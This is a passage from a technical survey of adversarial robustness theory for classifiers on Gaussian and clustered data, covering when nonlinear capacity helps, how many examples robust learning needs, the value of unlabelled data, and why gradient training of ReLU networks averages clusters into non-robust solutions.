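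r ≤ ½ √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂).

Weights along m₊ − m₋ achieve this bound, because they give all positive centres one score and all negative centres another. With 12 and 8 clusters, the best linear margin is 0.228, less than a third of 0.707. With one cluster per class, the formula gives 0.707, so a linear classifier is as good as any. With K clusters split evenly between the classes, it gives 1/√K, which shrinks as K grows.

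Beyond a radius of 0.228, a linear classifier must fail on whole clusters. The table shows the lowest robust risk when the noise is negligible.

| ℓ2 radius | Best linear classifier | Nearest-centre rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0 |

At a radius of 0.3, the best linear classifier misclassifies five of the eight negative clusters. At 0.6, no linear classifier does better than always predicting "+".

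A test without an adversary would not reveal any of this. With D = 2,000 and α = 1, the best linear boundary is about ten standard deviations from every centre, so the linear classifier almost never errs on unaltered inputs. Nonlinearity gains practically nothing in accuracy here and a great deal in robustness. (Whether training finds the nearest-centre rule is a separate question.)

### An early argument for flexible classifiers

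In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already proved a limit on the robustness of linear classifiers, which they measured as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with equal class shares and a threshold of zero, this average is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term proportional to standard risk. An accurate linear classifier therefore cannot be robust if the means are close.

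The limit for quadratic classifiers depends instead on how much the classes differ in the average products of pairs of coordinates. These averages can differ a lot even when the classes have the same mean, as with the narrow and wide classes above.

The main example uses tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and those with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels detects the brightness and makes no mistakes, but in one version with four pixels, a change of length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier that multiplies neighbouring pixels detects the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.707.

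Fawzi and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. A linear classifier had a test error of 7.0% and an average distance to the boundary of 0.08. A quadratic one had 1% and 0.19, and the most flexible one had 0.5% and 0.32. The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average. The search for the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer may find a larger one instead, so the true distances may be shorter, and not necessarily by the same amount for each classifier.

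They concluded that adversarial vulnerability comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for the task. That is right for the line images and for clustered data, but it cannot be a general explanation, because a quadratic classifier can do no better than a linear one on two Gaussians with equal covariance.

### A third class

With three Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line and whose noise is equal, the natural region for the middle class is a slab between two parallel boundaries. This takes little capacity, since an ordinary multiclass linear model, which gives each class a linear score and picks the highest, can produce a slab. But with an adversary, a classifier can do better by never predicting the middle class, as in the earlier example with class shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35.

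Theorem 5.1 of Dobriban and colleagues gives the best pair of parallel cuts against an ℓ2 adversary. Suppose the outer classes lie at −λ and λ and have equal shares π₁, the middle class has share π₀, and ε is less than λ/2. One candidate drops the middle class and uses a single cut at 0. The other uses cuts at −c and c, where

c = λ/2 + ln(π₀/π₁)/(λ − 2ε).

Each of these cuts would be optimal if the only classes were the middle class and the neighbour on that side. Which candidate is better depends on how common the middle class is.

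The best slab is never thinner than 2ε. If it were, the adversary could push every middle-class input out of it and still push inputs from the outer classes into it, so removing the slab would lower the robust risk. As the middle class becomes rarer, the best slab therefore disappears suddenly, while it is still at least 2ε wide.

For λ = 1, the formulas give these cutoffs:

| Radius ε | Drop the middle class if its share is below |
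|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 41% |

At ε = 0.1, ignoring the middle class is already best when all three classes are equally common. Keeping it is better only when its share exceeds 34%, and just above that cutoff the best slab is 1.08 wide. At ε = 0.3 with equally common classes, the best classifier that keeps the middle class has a robust risk of 0.56, and dropping the class lowers the risk to 0.49. The theorem compares only classifiers with parallel cuts.

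### An adversary who rewrites a few coordinates

In the earlier setting of two equally common classes with the same covariance, an ℓ0 adversary can change any k coordinates. If a linear classifier gives any weight to a coordinate, the adversary can fool it on every input by changing only that coordinate, making it large enough to decide the answer.

A linear classifier has a robust risk of 1 if it uses its input and ½ if it always gives the same answer. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) puts the risk at ½ in both cases.

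The paper's alternative is a truncated sum. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, sorts the products, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. The sign of the total determines the predicted class. An adversary gains little by making k coordinates enormous, because the rule discards extreme values. The paper proves that after an adversary changes k coordinates, the truncated sum differs from the original full sum by at most 8k times the largest original product.

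Suppose each of d coordinates has variance 1 and mean ±1/√d, so the standard risk of the Bayes classifier is 0.159. For a positive input, the worst attack on the truncated sum makes the k largest coordinates hugely negative. The rule then discards those and the next k largest, so the attack in effect removes the top 2k coordinates from the sum. With d = 10,000, a calculation based on this attack gives a robust risk of about 0.18 for k = 1, 0.36 for k = 10, and more than 0.5 for k = 20.

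Delgosha and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the adversary has almost no effect on the truncated rule's error if k is well below √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. If k is well above √d, no classifier does much better than guessing. Their bound is loose at moderate sizes. With a million coordinates and one change, it guarantees only that the robust risk is below 0.37.

The threshold is near √d because each coordinate differs only slightly between the classes. To erase the difference in one coordinate, the adversary needs to change that coordinate in only a fraction 0.4/√d of inputs. Doing this independently for all d coordinates takes about 0.4√d changes per input on average. With d = 10,000, that is 40 changes, and an adversary allowed 60 can almost always erase all information about the label.

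Sometimes truncation is not enough and the classifier should discard a coordinate. In one of their examples, the first coordinate has mean d^(−1/3), much larger than the other means, and the best choice under their bound is to discard it. This reverses the advice for an ℓ∞ adversary, which is to keep strong coordinates and discard weak ones. The advice differs because an ℓ0 adversary can overwrite a strong coordinate, while an ℓ∞ adversary can only change it slightly.

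The paper also cites earlier work as showing that every piecewise linear classifier fails completely in this setting, including deep networks with ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise). This claim is too strong, because the truncated sum is itself piecewise linear. A network of ReLU units can compute the larger of two numbers, so it can sort a list and add up the middle of it. A deep network can therefore represent this robust rule, unlike a linear classifier.

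### How the optimal boundary moves as the adversary gets stronger

At ε = 0, the optimal robust classifier is the Bayes classifier. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived equations for how the optimal robust classifier's boundary moves as ε grows.

Take a region on the line that ends at b, and write p₁ and p₀ for share times density of the class inside and the class outside. At the optimum,

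p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε),

which is the balance condition from the example with different variances. Differentiating it at ε = 0 gives the initial speed of the boundary:

db/dε = −p′(b) / (p₀′(b) − p₁′(b)), where p = p₀ + p₁.

The denominator is positive, so the boundary moves towards sparser data. It moves slowly if the two curves cross steeply, because even a small move then reduces accuracy a lot. For the narrow and wide classes, the speed is 1.25. The predicted boundary for ε = 0.1 is therefore 1.697, and the exact value is 1.699.

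García Trillos and Murray consider an example where one class has mean 0 and variance 1 and the other has mean 2 and variance 4. The Bayes region for the first class runs from −2.57 to 1.24. At ε = 0.1, the balance conditions give a region from −2.83 to 1.31. Both ends move outwards, the left more than three times as far as the right.

They prove that, on the line, these equations give the best of all classifiers when ε is small enough. The densities must be smooth and cross at finitely many points, and their slopes must differ at each crossing. The proof works by matching inputs near each cut and extending the optimal transport theorem to unequal class shares. A small enough adversary therefore does not change the optimal number of cuts. If the Bayes classifier has six cuts, so does the optimal robust one, and a model that can make only five cannot be optimal.

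In higher dimensions, the boundary can also bend. Let n point out of the region, and let H be the boundary's total curvature, which is positive where the region bulges outwards. For an ℓ2 adversary, the initial outward speed is

v = −(∂p/∂n + pH) / (∂p₀/∂n − ∂p₁/∂n).

The term with H pushes bulges in and fills dents, so the boundary tends to become shorter and smoother. The boundary moves as it would under an explicit penalty on its length, weighted by the density of the data. On a flat boundary, H is zero, so only the slope of the density matters. In higher dimensions, the guarantee that the moving boundary stays optimal depends on the equation having a well-behaved solution, which the paper assumes.

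The two terms can oppose each other. With the narrow and wide classes in d dimensions, the Bayes boundary is a sphere. The falling density pushes the sphere outwards, and the sphere's curvature pulls it inwards. The net speed is 1.25 in one dimension, 0.79 in two dimensions and about 0.34 in very high dimensions.

In another of their examples, inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, and the probability of the outer label equals the distance from the centre. Because the density is flat, only curvature moves the boundary. The Bayes region for the inner label is a disc of radius 0.5, and its radius initially shrinks at speed 1 as ε grows. Solving their balance condition for larger ε gives a radius of 0.44 at ε = 0.05 and 0.35 at ε = 0.089. At about that point, giving every input the outer label becomes better than using any concentric disc. As with the middle slab, the region disappears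 while it is still fairly large. The equations only follow an existing boundary, so they do not predict such jumps, which is why García Trillos and Murray restrict their guarantee to small ε.

### How much capacity is enough

A richer family of classifiers can lower the best possible robust risk only until the family contains the optimal robust boundary. For two Gaussians on the line with different variances, two thresholds are enough to form that boundary.

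Whether a nonlinear classifier wins depends on the robust boundary, which may be more or less complicated than the Bayes boundary. Against an ℓ0 adversary, a nonlinear rule is necessary even though the Bayes classifier is linear. With three classes, an adversary can make one cut better than two. So simple models' accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to how much capacity robustness requires.

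The number of parameters is a poor guide too. Min and Vidal describe a network with one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit computes the overlap μₖ·x, sets it to 0 if it is negative, and raises it to a power p. The network adds the results for positive clusters and subtracts those for negative ones. With 12 clusters in one class and 8 in the other, it has 20 hidden units whatever the value of p.

The power p determines how robust this network is. Suppose the noise is negligible and the input is a negative centre. If p = 1, the network sums the overlaps, so the adversary can add a small overlap with each of the 12 positive centres while reducing the input's overlap with its own centre. The smallest successful perturbation has length 1/√13, or 0.277. If p = 3, the network cubes the overlaps, so small ones almost vanish. The best attack then moves the input towards a single positive centre, and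 the margin is 0.707. The two networks have the same size and weights, but the first is only slightly more robust than the best linear classifier, while the second is as robust as any classifier can be.

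## Why does robust learning need more data, and can capacity reduce the need?

The results so far assume that we know the distribution of the data. In practice, a learner has to estimate the class means from examples, and an adversary can exploit the errors in the estimate. For two Gaussian classes, learning a robust classifier can take many times more examples than learning an accurate one. No choice of model family removes this gap for Gaussian data, although one simple nonlinear step eliminates it for some other kinds of data.

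### One example or many

Schmidt and colleagues studied two equally common Gaussian classes with d coordinates and an ℓ∞ adversary. The mean has length √d, so a typical coordinate of the mean is about ±1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which may grow with d up to a constant times d^(1/4). At that upper limit, when d is large, a single coordinate is nearly useless for telling the classes apart, but all of them together identify the class almost perfectly.

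Their learner multiplies each of n examples by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. They proved upper bounds for this learner and a lower bound for all learners:

- If σ is at most about d^(1/4)/11, a single example is enough for a standard risk of 1%, with high probability.
- If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, a single example is also enough for a robust risk of 1% as long as ε is at most ¼d^(−1/4). For larger ε, up to ¼, 64ε²√d examples are enough.
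- If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d), every learning rule has a robust risk of at least ½(1 − 1/d), averaged over means whose coordinates come from a standard Gaussian.

When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the last bound is of order ε²√d/ln d. For a fixed radius, robust learning therefore needs √d times as many examples as standard learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Bhagoji and colleagues write the same rates with d in place of √d because they measure the radius in units of the noise, as β = ε/σ. Since σ² is proportional to √d, β²d is proportional to ε²√d.

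### How small errors add up under attack

Averaging n examples leaves an error of typical size σ/√n in each weight. On an unaltered input, these errors mostly cancel because they are independent of the noise in that input. An ℓ∞ adversary shifts every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the effects of the errors add up.

A direct calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the coordinates of the mean come from a standard Gaussian and d is large, and write k = √(1 + σ²/n). The true mean contributes 1 per coordinate to the classifier's score, while the attack removes ε times the average size of a weight, which is about 0.80k. The result is

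R_rob ≈ Φ( (0.80εk − 1) √d/(σk) ).

With a million coordinates, σ = 15.8 (half of d^(1/4)) and ε = 0.25, the standard risk after one example is only about 0.003%. But k is 15.8, so the attack removes 3.2 per coordinate from a signal of 1, and the classifier gets nearly every input wrong. If the learner knew the mean exactly, k would be 1, the attack would remove only 0.2 per coordinate, and the robust risk would be nearly zero. For the signal to outweigh the attack, the number of examples n must exceed roughly 0.64ε²σ², which grows like √d when ε is fixed and σ grows like d^(1/4).

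### Why no model family escapes

The proof of the lower bound uses a fixed shift, as does the proof that linear classifiers are optimal, but here the adversary bases the shift on the training examples. Given those examples, the best estimate of the mean, μ̂, is the average multiplied by n/(σ² + n). Also given the examples, the next input comes from a Gaussian centred at μ̂ if it is positive and at −μ̂ if it is negative, with the same covariance in both cases.

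If no coordinate of μ̂ is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract μ̂ from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look the same, and every classifier has an average robust risk of at least ½. With few examples, the coordinates are nearly always this small because the factor n/(σ² + n) shrinks them.

The adversary doesn't need to know anything about the classifier, because the same shift defeats a linear rule, a deep network or any other classifier trained on the same examples. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The bound also holds without an adversary if the class means drift by up to ε per coordinate after training.

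Bhagoji and colleagues went further and found the exact minimum. They set the noise variance to 1 and draw each coordinate of the mean from a Gaussian with variance 1/m. Once the learner has seen n examples, it faces an ordinary two-Gaussian problem with known means ±μ̂, for which the lowest robust risk is Φ(−α). Here α is the length of μ̂ that remains, in noise units, after the adversary's best shift. Averaging over the possible examples gives

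lowest average robust risk = E[ Φ(−α(μ̂)) ],

where the coordinates of μ̂ are independent Gaussians with variance n/(m(m + n)). Their Theorem 3 writes this average as a single probability, P(V ∈ S(ρ, ερ)) with ρ² = m(m + n)/n. V consists of a vector x and a number t, all independent standard Gaussians. The set S(a, b) contains the points with t ≥ 0 where x is the sum of a vector of length at most ta and b times an allowed change of size 1.

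(The formula leaves out a small term. The learner's remaining uncertainty about the mean adds 1/(m + n) to the variance of the next input, which Schmidt and colleagues include.)

Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the best learning rule shrinks the average of the examples to get μ̂, soft-thresholds μ̂ by ε, and uses the result as the weights. The table compares this rule with the plain average under Schmidt and colleagues' scaling, with σ = ½d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25. The figures are approximate calculations that include the missing term.

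| Coordinates | Examples for 1% standard risk | Examples for 1% robust risk, plain average | Examples for 1% robust risk, best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| 100 million | 1 | 117 | 37 |

The best rule needs fewer examples than the plain average because it ignores the many coordinates that an adversary could cancel. The number of examples it needs eventually grows like ε²√d/ln d, so the general lower bound has the right order, although its constants are loose. With 100 million coordinates, the simplified bound rules out learning from one example but not from two.

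The best learning rule always produces a linear classifier, so a deep network trained on the same examples can't do better on average, however many there are.

Advance knowledge of the mean could help, since the lower bound assumes that the learner knows only the Gaussian distribution the mean was drawn from. For example, if the learner knew that the coordinates came in groups of 100 with equal means, it could average within each group, which would reduce the estimation error as much as having 100 times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues note that convolution and pooling layers already build some knowledge about images into networks, and suggest that building in more could make robust learning easier. Such knowledge narrows the set of classifiers the learner considers, which is the opposite of adding capacity.

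### When thresholding the inputs saves data

In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either black or white. The positive class has a pattern of d signs, and the negative class has the same pattern with every sign flipped. Each coordinate matches the pattern of its class with probability ½ + τ. Without an adversary, this Bernoulli model is about as easy to learn as the Gaussian one, since one example gives a standard risk of 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

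Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. For τ of that size, bringing the robust risk clearly below ½ takes at least a constant times ε²d/log d examples. For a fixed radius, this bound grows faster with d than the Gaussian rate, but linear classifiers can only withstand radii of about the size of τ, where the bound is about √d/log d. Above a radius of 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data.

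A nonlinear classifier can first replace each coordinate with its sign. An adversary with a radius below 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that is exactly +1 or −1, so this step restores the original input. Robust risk then equals standard risk, and one example is enough.

With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.125, a linear classifier that learned from one example drops to about chance at a radius of 0.0625, while one that uses the exact pattern drops to about chance at 0.25. With thresholding, one example is enough for robustness at every radius below 1.

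A linear classifier can't threshold its inputs, so in this model extra capacity lowers both the best possible robust risk and the number of examples needed. But thresholding requires very little capacity, and the threshold doesn't have to be learned. On Gaussian data, thresholding fails because many coordinates lie close to 0, where a small perturbation changes their sign.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed thresholding filters, after which it needed far fewer examples to become robust. The original network could have learned these filters, so the change could only reduce its capacity. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. So the MNIST network benefited from having the right nonlinear step built in,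 and a larger network that had to learn the step would have needed more data.

### How fast the remaining error falls

The square-root gap concerns learning from few examples when the classes are easy to tell apart. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, by Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), instead covers learning from many examples, when the learner is nearing the optimal robust classifier. Its analysis allows any shared covariance and any convex symmetric set of changes, without assuming that the mean comes from a known distribution.

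It measures difficulty by the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, defined as

r = 2 √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ),

where z is the adversary's best shift. This is twice the α used above, and the lowest robust risk is Φ(−r/2). The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio has z = 0 and can be misleading. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates with noise variance 1, and an ℓ∞ adversary has radius 0.06. A mean of 0.06 in every coordinate and a mean of 6 in a single coordinate both have length 6, so the two problems are equally easy without an attack. Under attack, no classifier beats chance on the first, while the lowest risk on the second is about one in a billion.

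The excess risk of a classifier is the difference between its robust risk and the lowest possible one. The paper gives a learning rule whose excess risk is at most of order

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n,

and proves that no rule can improve on this by more than lower-order factors for every problem with the same r. The abstract in the conference proceedings has an exponent of r²/2 instead of r²/8, which fits a definition of r without the factor of 2. Written in terms of α, both versions then give e^(−α²/2).

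The rule estimates the mean and covariance, solves the adversary's optimisation problem using those estimates, and returns a linear classifier. Its excess risk falls as 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n, because near the optimum a small error in the weights has only a second-order effect on the risk. With unlimited data, the plain average used by Schmidt and colleagues becomes the Bayes classifier, which is not always the best robust classifier. For example, when one coordinate has mean 1.1, the other 49 have mean 0.1, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1, the average's robust risk levels off at 0.199, while the lowest possible value is 0.159.

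The lower bound again relies on the fixed shift and implies that robust learning at a given r is at least as hard as standard learning with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The upper bound shows that it is not much harder, so the adversary slows learning mainly by reducing the signal.

This matters more at larger radii. With equal noise in every direction, ‖μ‖ = 10 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the exponential factor is only 2.7 times larger than without an adversary. At a radius of 1, it is about 13,000 times larger. But the lowest possible risk also rises by a similar factor, from about 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁹, so the robust learner does not do much worse relative to what is achievable.

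### More data can widen the accuracy gap

More examples bring a robust learner closer to the optimal robust classifier, but they also bring an ordinary learner closer to the Bayes classifier. If these two classifiers differ, the robust learner's disadvantage on unaltered inputs can grow as the dataset grows.

In the earlier example with one strong coordinate and 100 weak ones, an ordinary learner can use the plain average as its weights, and a robust learner can soft-threshold that average by the radius of 0.2. The table gives both learners' approximate standard risks.

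| Examples | Ordinary learner | Robust learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With 10 examples, the robust learner is slightly more accurate even without an attack, because thresholding removes some of the noise that dominates the estimates of the weak coordinates. As the estimates improve, the ordinary learner gains accuracy from these coordinates. The robust learner discards them, and its standard risk rises slightly between 100 and 1,000 examples.

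Chen and colleagues (2020) proved that the gap can widen in this way in both the Gaussian and the Bernoulli model. This fits what Tsipras and colleagues saw on images as they added training data. The robust learner here is converging to the classifier it should find, so the growing gap doesn't mean that it generalises badly.

### Most of the extra data need no labels

In the Gaussian model, robust learning needs many examples because it needs an accurate estimate of the mean, and unlabelled inputs can supply most of the information for that estimate. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for self-training. The learner first builds a rough classifier from a few labelled examples. It then uses the classifier to guess labels for many unlabelled inputs, and averages those inputs as if the guesses were correct.

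The guesses don't need to be very accurate. If a third of them are wrong, the wrong ones cancel half of the right ones, and the average still points along μ but at a third of its usual length. The shorter length doesn't matter because a linear classifier with a threshold of zero depends only on the direction of its weights. The noise in the average shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough to reach a standard risk of one third. When the number of coordinates d is large enough, 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled examples bring the robust risk below 0.1%. Self-training achieves the same with n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled ones. For n₀ = 100, ε = 0.25 and d = 100 million, that means either 25,000 labelled examples or 100 labelled examples plus 1.8 million unlabelled ones. Self-training uses about 72 times as many examples in total, but unlabelled inputs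 are often much cheaper.

The unlabelled inputs must be relevant to the task. If only a fraction a of them come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs 1/a² times as many in total. For example, if a tenth of the inputs are relevant, it needs 100 times as many.

Other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that a method using unlabelled examples can match the sample complexity of the labelled method up to constant factors. Zhai and colleagues also showed that robust learning need not use more labels than standard learning. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap between standard and robust learning to a broader family of Gaussian models. Its learner needs two labelled examples to reach a standard risk of 1%, one to fit the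 weights and one to fit the threshold.

Self-training also improves robustness on photographs. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10. Compared with the same kind of adversarial training without the extra images, this raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 55.4% to 62.5%, and standard accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images alone did not produce robustness, since ordinary self-training on them reached 96.4% standard accuracy but 0% under attack.

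Training on 531,000 extra SVHN images with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern, which suggests that a shortage of inputs limits robustness on these datasets.

### Other model families and recent results

For linear classifiers, the extra data needed for robustness is limited. An attack only shifts the classifier's threshold for each class, so the robust errors in each class still fill a half-space, and standard learning theory for half-spaces applies. On any distribution, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to get within a fixed amount of the lowest robust error a linear classifier can achieve, ignoring computing time. The Gaussian gap, from one example to about √d, is well below this limit.

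Other families have no such limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust learning can need arbitrarily more examples than standard learning, and for some families infinitely many. It also proves that a tiny share of the possible perturbations can cause this difficulty. For one family, a learner that only has to withstand all but a small fraction of the perturbations needs at most a constant factor more examples than a standard learner.

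Capacity can help in the infinite case. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that every family with a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of capacity) is robustly learnable, but in some cases only if the learner may return a classifier from outside the family. In those cases, the learner needs a richer set of classifiers to learn a robust one from a finite number of examples, even though the true rule may be simple. This cannot happen with two Gaussians, because the best learning rule always returns a linear classifier.

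Kumano asked how many examples a transformer needs when it learns from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The transformer first goes through adversarial training on many Gaussian tasks that share a mean and covariance but have randomly rotated axes. On a new task, it needs only one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest standard risk, but it needs a number of examples proportional to √d to come equally close to the lowest robust risk. This difference appears when the attack almost cancels the mean, and it remains at any fixed depth.

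Depth still matters because the best robust weights depend on the covariance, and each layer of this simplified transformer can multiply by the covariance roughly once. Kumano proved that, as the number of examples grows, the network can reach the optimal weights if it has as many layers as there are different noise levels among the directions that carry signal. In an experiment with 10 noise levels, a network with 10 layers essentially reached the lowest robust risk, though one with two layers came close. So a learner may need capacity to calculate the right classifier even when that classifier is linear.

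Two papers from November 2026 relate how hard learning is to the shape of the decision boundary. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) studies standard Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels. It considers only classifiers for which an input lies within r of the boundary with probability at most Kr, for every r. A learner can then get within a of the best such classifier's error in time d^(Õ(K²/a⁴)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The number of examples can't exceed the running time, so both are polynomial in d for fixed K and a. Earlier methods had a similar running time but didn't produce a robust classifier.

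*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives the best possible learning rates for more general classes of data, and these rates also depend on the geometry of the decision boundary. In both papers, the relevant notion of capacity is how much boundary a classifier can place near the data. A network with a billion parameters satisfies the first paper's restriction, just as a linear classifier does, if its boundary is short and smooth.

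## Does training find the robust classifier when one exists?

On clustered Gaussian data, a small ReLU network can be as robust as any classifier, but ordinary training produces one that is about as fragile as a linear classifier. Adding hidden units does not fix this, but changing the activation function or the labels can.

The data are again K equally common Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1. With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters and little noise, the best linear classifier withstands ℓ2 attacks up to a radius of 0.228, and no classifier withstands more than 0.707.

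A ReLU network can reach that limit with 20 hidden units. Unit k outputs μₖ·x − 0.293 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds the outputs for positive clusters and subtracts those for negative ones. At a cluster centre, only that cluster's unit is active. To change the label, an adversary must either switch this unit off or make units of the other class outweigh it. A direct calculation without noise shows that both require a change of at least 0.707.

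### Gradient flow and implicit bias

To train a network, we choose a loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The parameters then follow a smooth path, which is easier to analyse.

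A large network can usually fit the training labels in many ways, some much more robust than others. Which one we get depends on the training procedure. Researchers call a procedure's tendency to reach particular solutions its implicit bias.

Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, described the implicit bias of gradient flow for a broad family of networks, including two-layer ReLU networks, trained with the logistic or exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough that every training example has the right label, the parameters θ grow without limit, but their proportions settle down. They approach a stationary point of the problem

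minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the minimum. Roughly, training moves towards networks that fit every label confidently with small weights.

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector w. The smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 therefore also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. This link between small weights and robustness does not hold for networks with hidden units, as the following new calculation shows.

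In an example with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters and no noise, one hidden unit can respond to all 12 positive clusters if its input weights are the sum of their centres. If we balance the two layers, a hidden unit with input weights w (including any bias term) and output weight v adds |v|‖w‖ to the objective. The sum of the centres has length √12, so the shared unit adds about 3.5, whereas 12 separate units add 1 each, for a total of 12.

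| Network | Hidden units | ½‖θ‖² | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One averaged unit per class | 2 | 6.3 | 0.224 |
| One unit per cluster, no bias terms | 20 | 20 | 0.277 |
| One unit per cluster, with the bias terms above | 20 | 29.5 | 0.707 |

The smallest network is the least robust. It does slightly worse than even the best linear classifier, because wherever both of its units are active, it is a linear classifier with a suboptimal threshold.

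### Proofs that training misses the robust network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can miss a robust two-layer ReLU network even when one exists. Their training examples are m nearly perpendicular points of length √d in d dimensions. They first construct a network with one hidden unit per example that can be fooled only by a change proportional to √d. They then show that, if neither class is rare, a much smaller change, of order √(d/m), is enough to fool the network at any stationary point of the small-weights problem.

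The successful attack uses the same vector z for every training example. To get z, the adversary adds up the positive examples, subtracts the negative ones and rescales the result. Subtracting z from any positive example, or adding it to any negative one, changes the network's classification. Since z depends only on the training data, it also works on every network that gradient flow could reach, whatever its width or initial weights.

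The theorem covers only attacks on the training examples, not new inputs, and only small datasets, with at most about d/3 examples even if they are exactly perpendicular. In experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of perturbation changed the labels of almost all examples in much larger datasets. Making the network wider did not change the size of the perturbation needed.

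Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations by using K Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The training set can be arbitrarily large, but must have somewhat more examples than clusters. Gradient flow then produces a network that is accurate on new inputs but can be fooled by an ℓ2 perturbation of order 1/√K when the centres have length 1. A single perturbation again fools the network on almost every input.

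This result holds at any width. A network with far more parameters than examples does not overfit, so the extra capacity does not reduce accuracy. It does not improve robustness either, even though a wide enough network can represent a classifier that withstands attacks of a fixed size, regardless of the number of clusters.

### Why the hidden units average the clusters

The small-weights problem describes where training ends after a very long time. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied how training gets there when the initial weights are small. In that case, training has two phases. In the first, the hidden units change direction but stay small. In the second, they keep their new directions and grow until the network fits the labels.

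During the first phase, every cluster centre that activates a unit affects its direction. If the unit's output weight is positive, positive centres pull it towards themselves and negative centres push it away. With a ReLU, all active centres pull equally hard. For example, if such a unit has a cosine of 0.8 with one positive centre and 0.6 with another, it turns towards the average of the two.

Min and Vidal tested this with 6 positive and 4 negative clusters in 1,000 dimensions and a network with 2,000 hidden units. After training, all the units that mattered pointed towards either the average of the positive centres or the average of the negative ones. The network therefore behaved as if it had only two units, although it had 200 for each cluster.

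Their paper proved how the units turn in a simplified case, where the training examples are the cluster centres, and conjectured the final outcome. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the conjecture in *Feature Averaging*, for gradient descent with finite step sizes. They kept the output weights fixed and trained the rest with the logistic loss on noisy clusters. After a finite number of steps, the weights of every hidden unit are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. Accuracy is then nearly perfect on unaltered inputs but nearly zero under an attack of order 1/√K.

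This proof matters because the earlier theorems describe a limit that training may approach extremely slowly. However, it requires the number of dimensions to be at least of order K¹⁰, which is 10 billion for 10 clusters, and the number of examples to be at least of order K⁷. These conditions are probably much stronger than necessary, since Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in an experiment with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

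### Training on cluster labels

Giving the network more informative labels is one way to stop the averaging. Li and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network to predict which cluster an input came from, then added up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a positive or negative answer. Under the same conditions as before, they proved that each hidden unit then points at a single cluster centre and that the classifier withstands attacks of a fixed size, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

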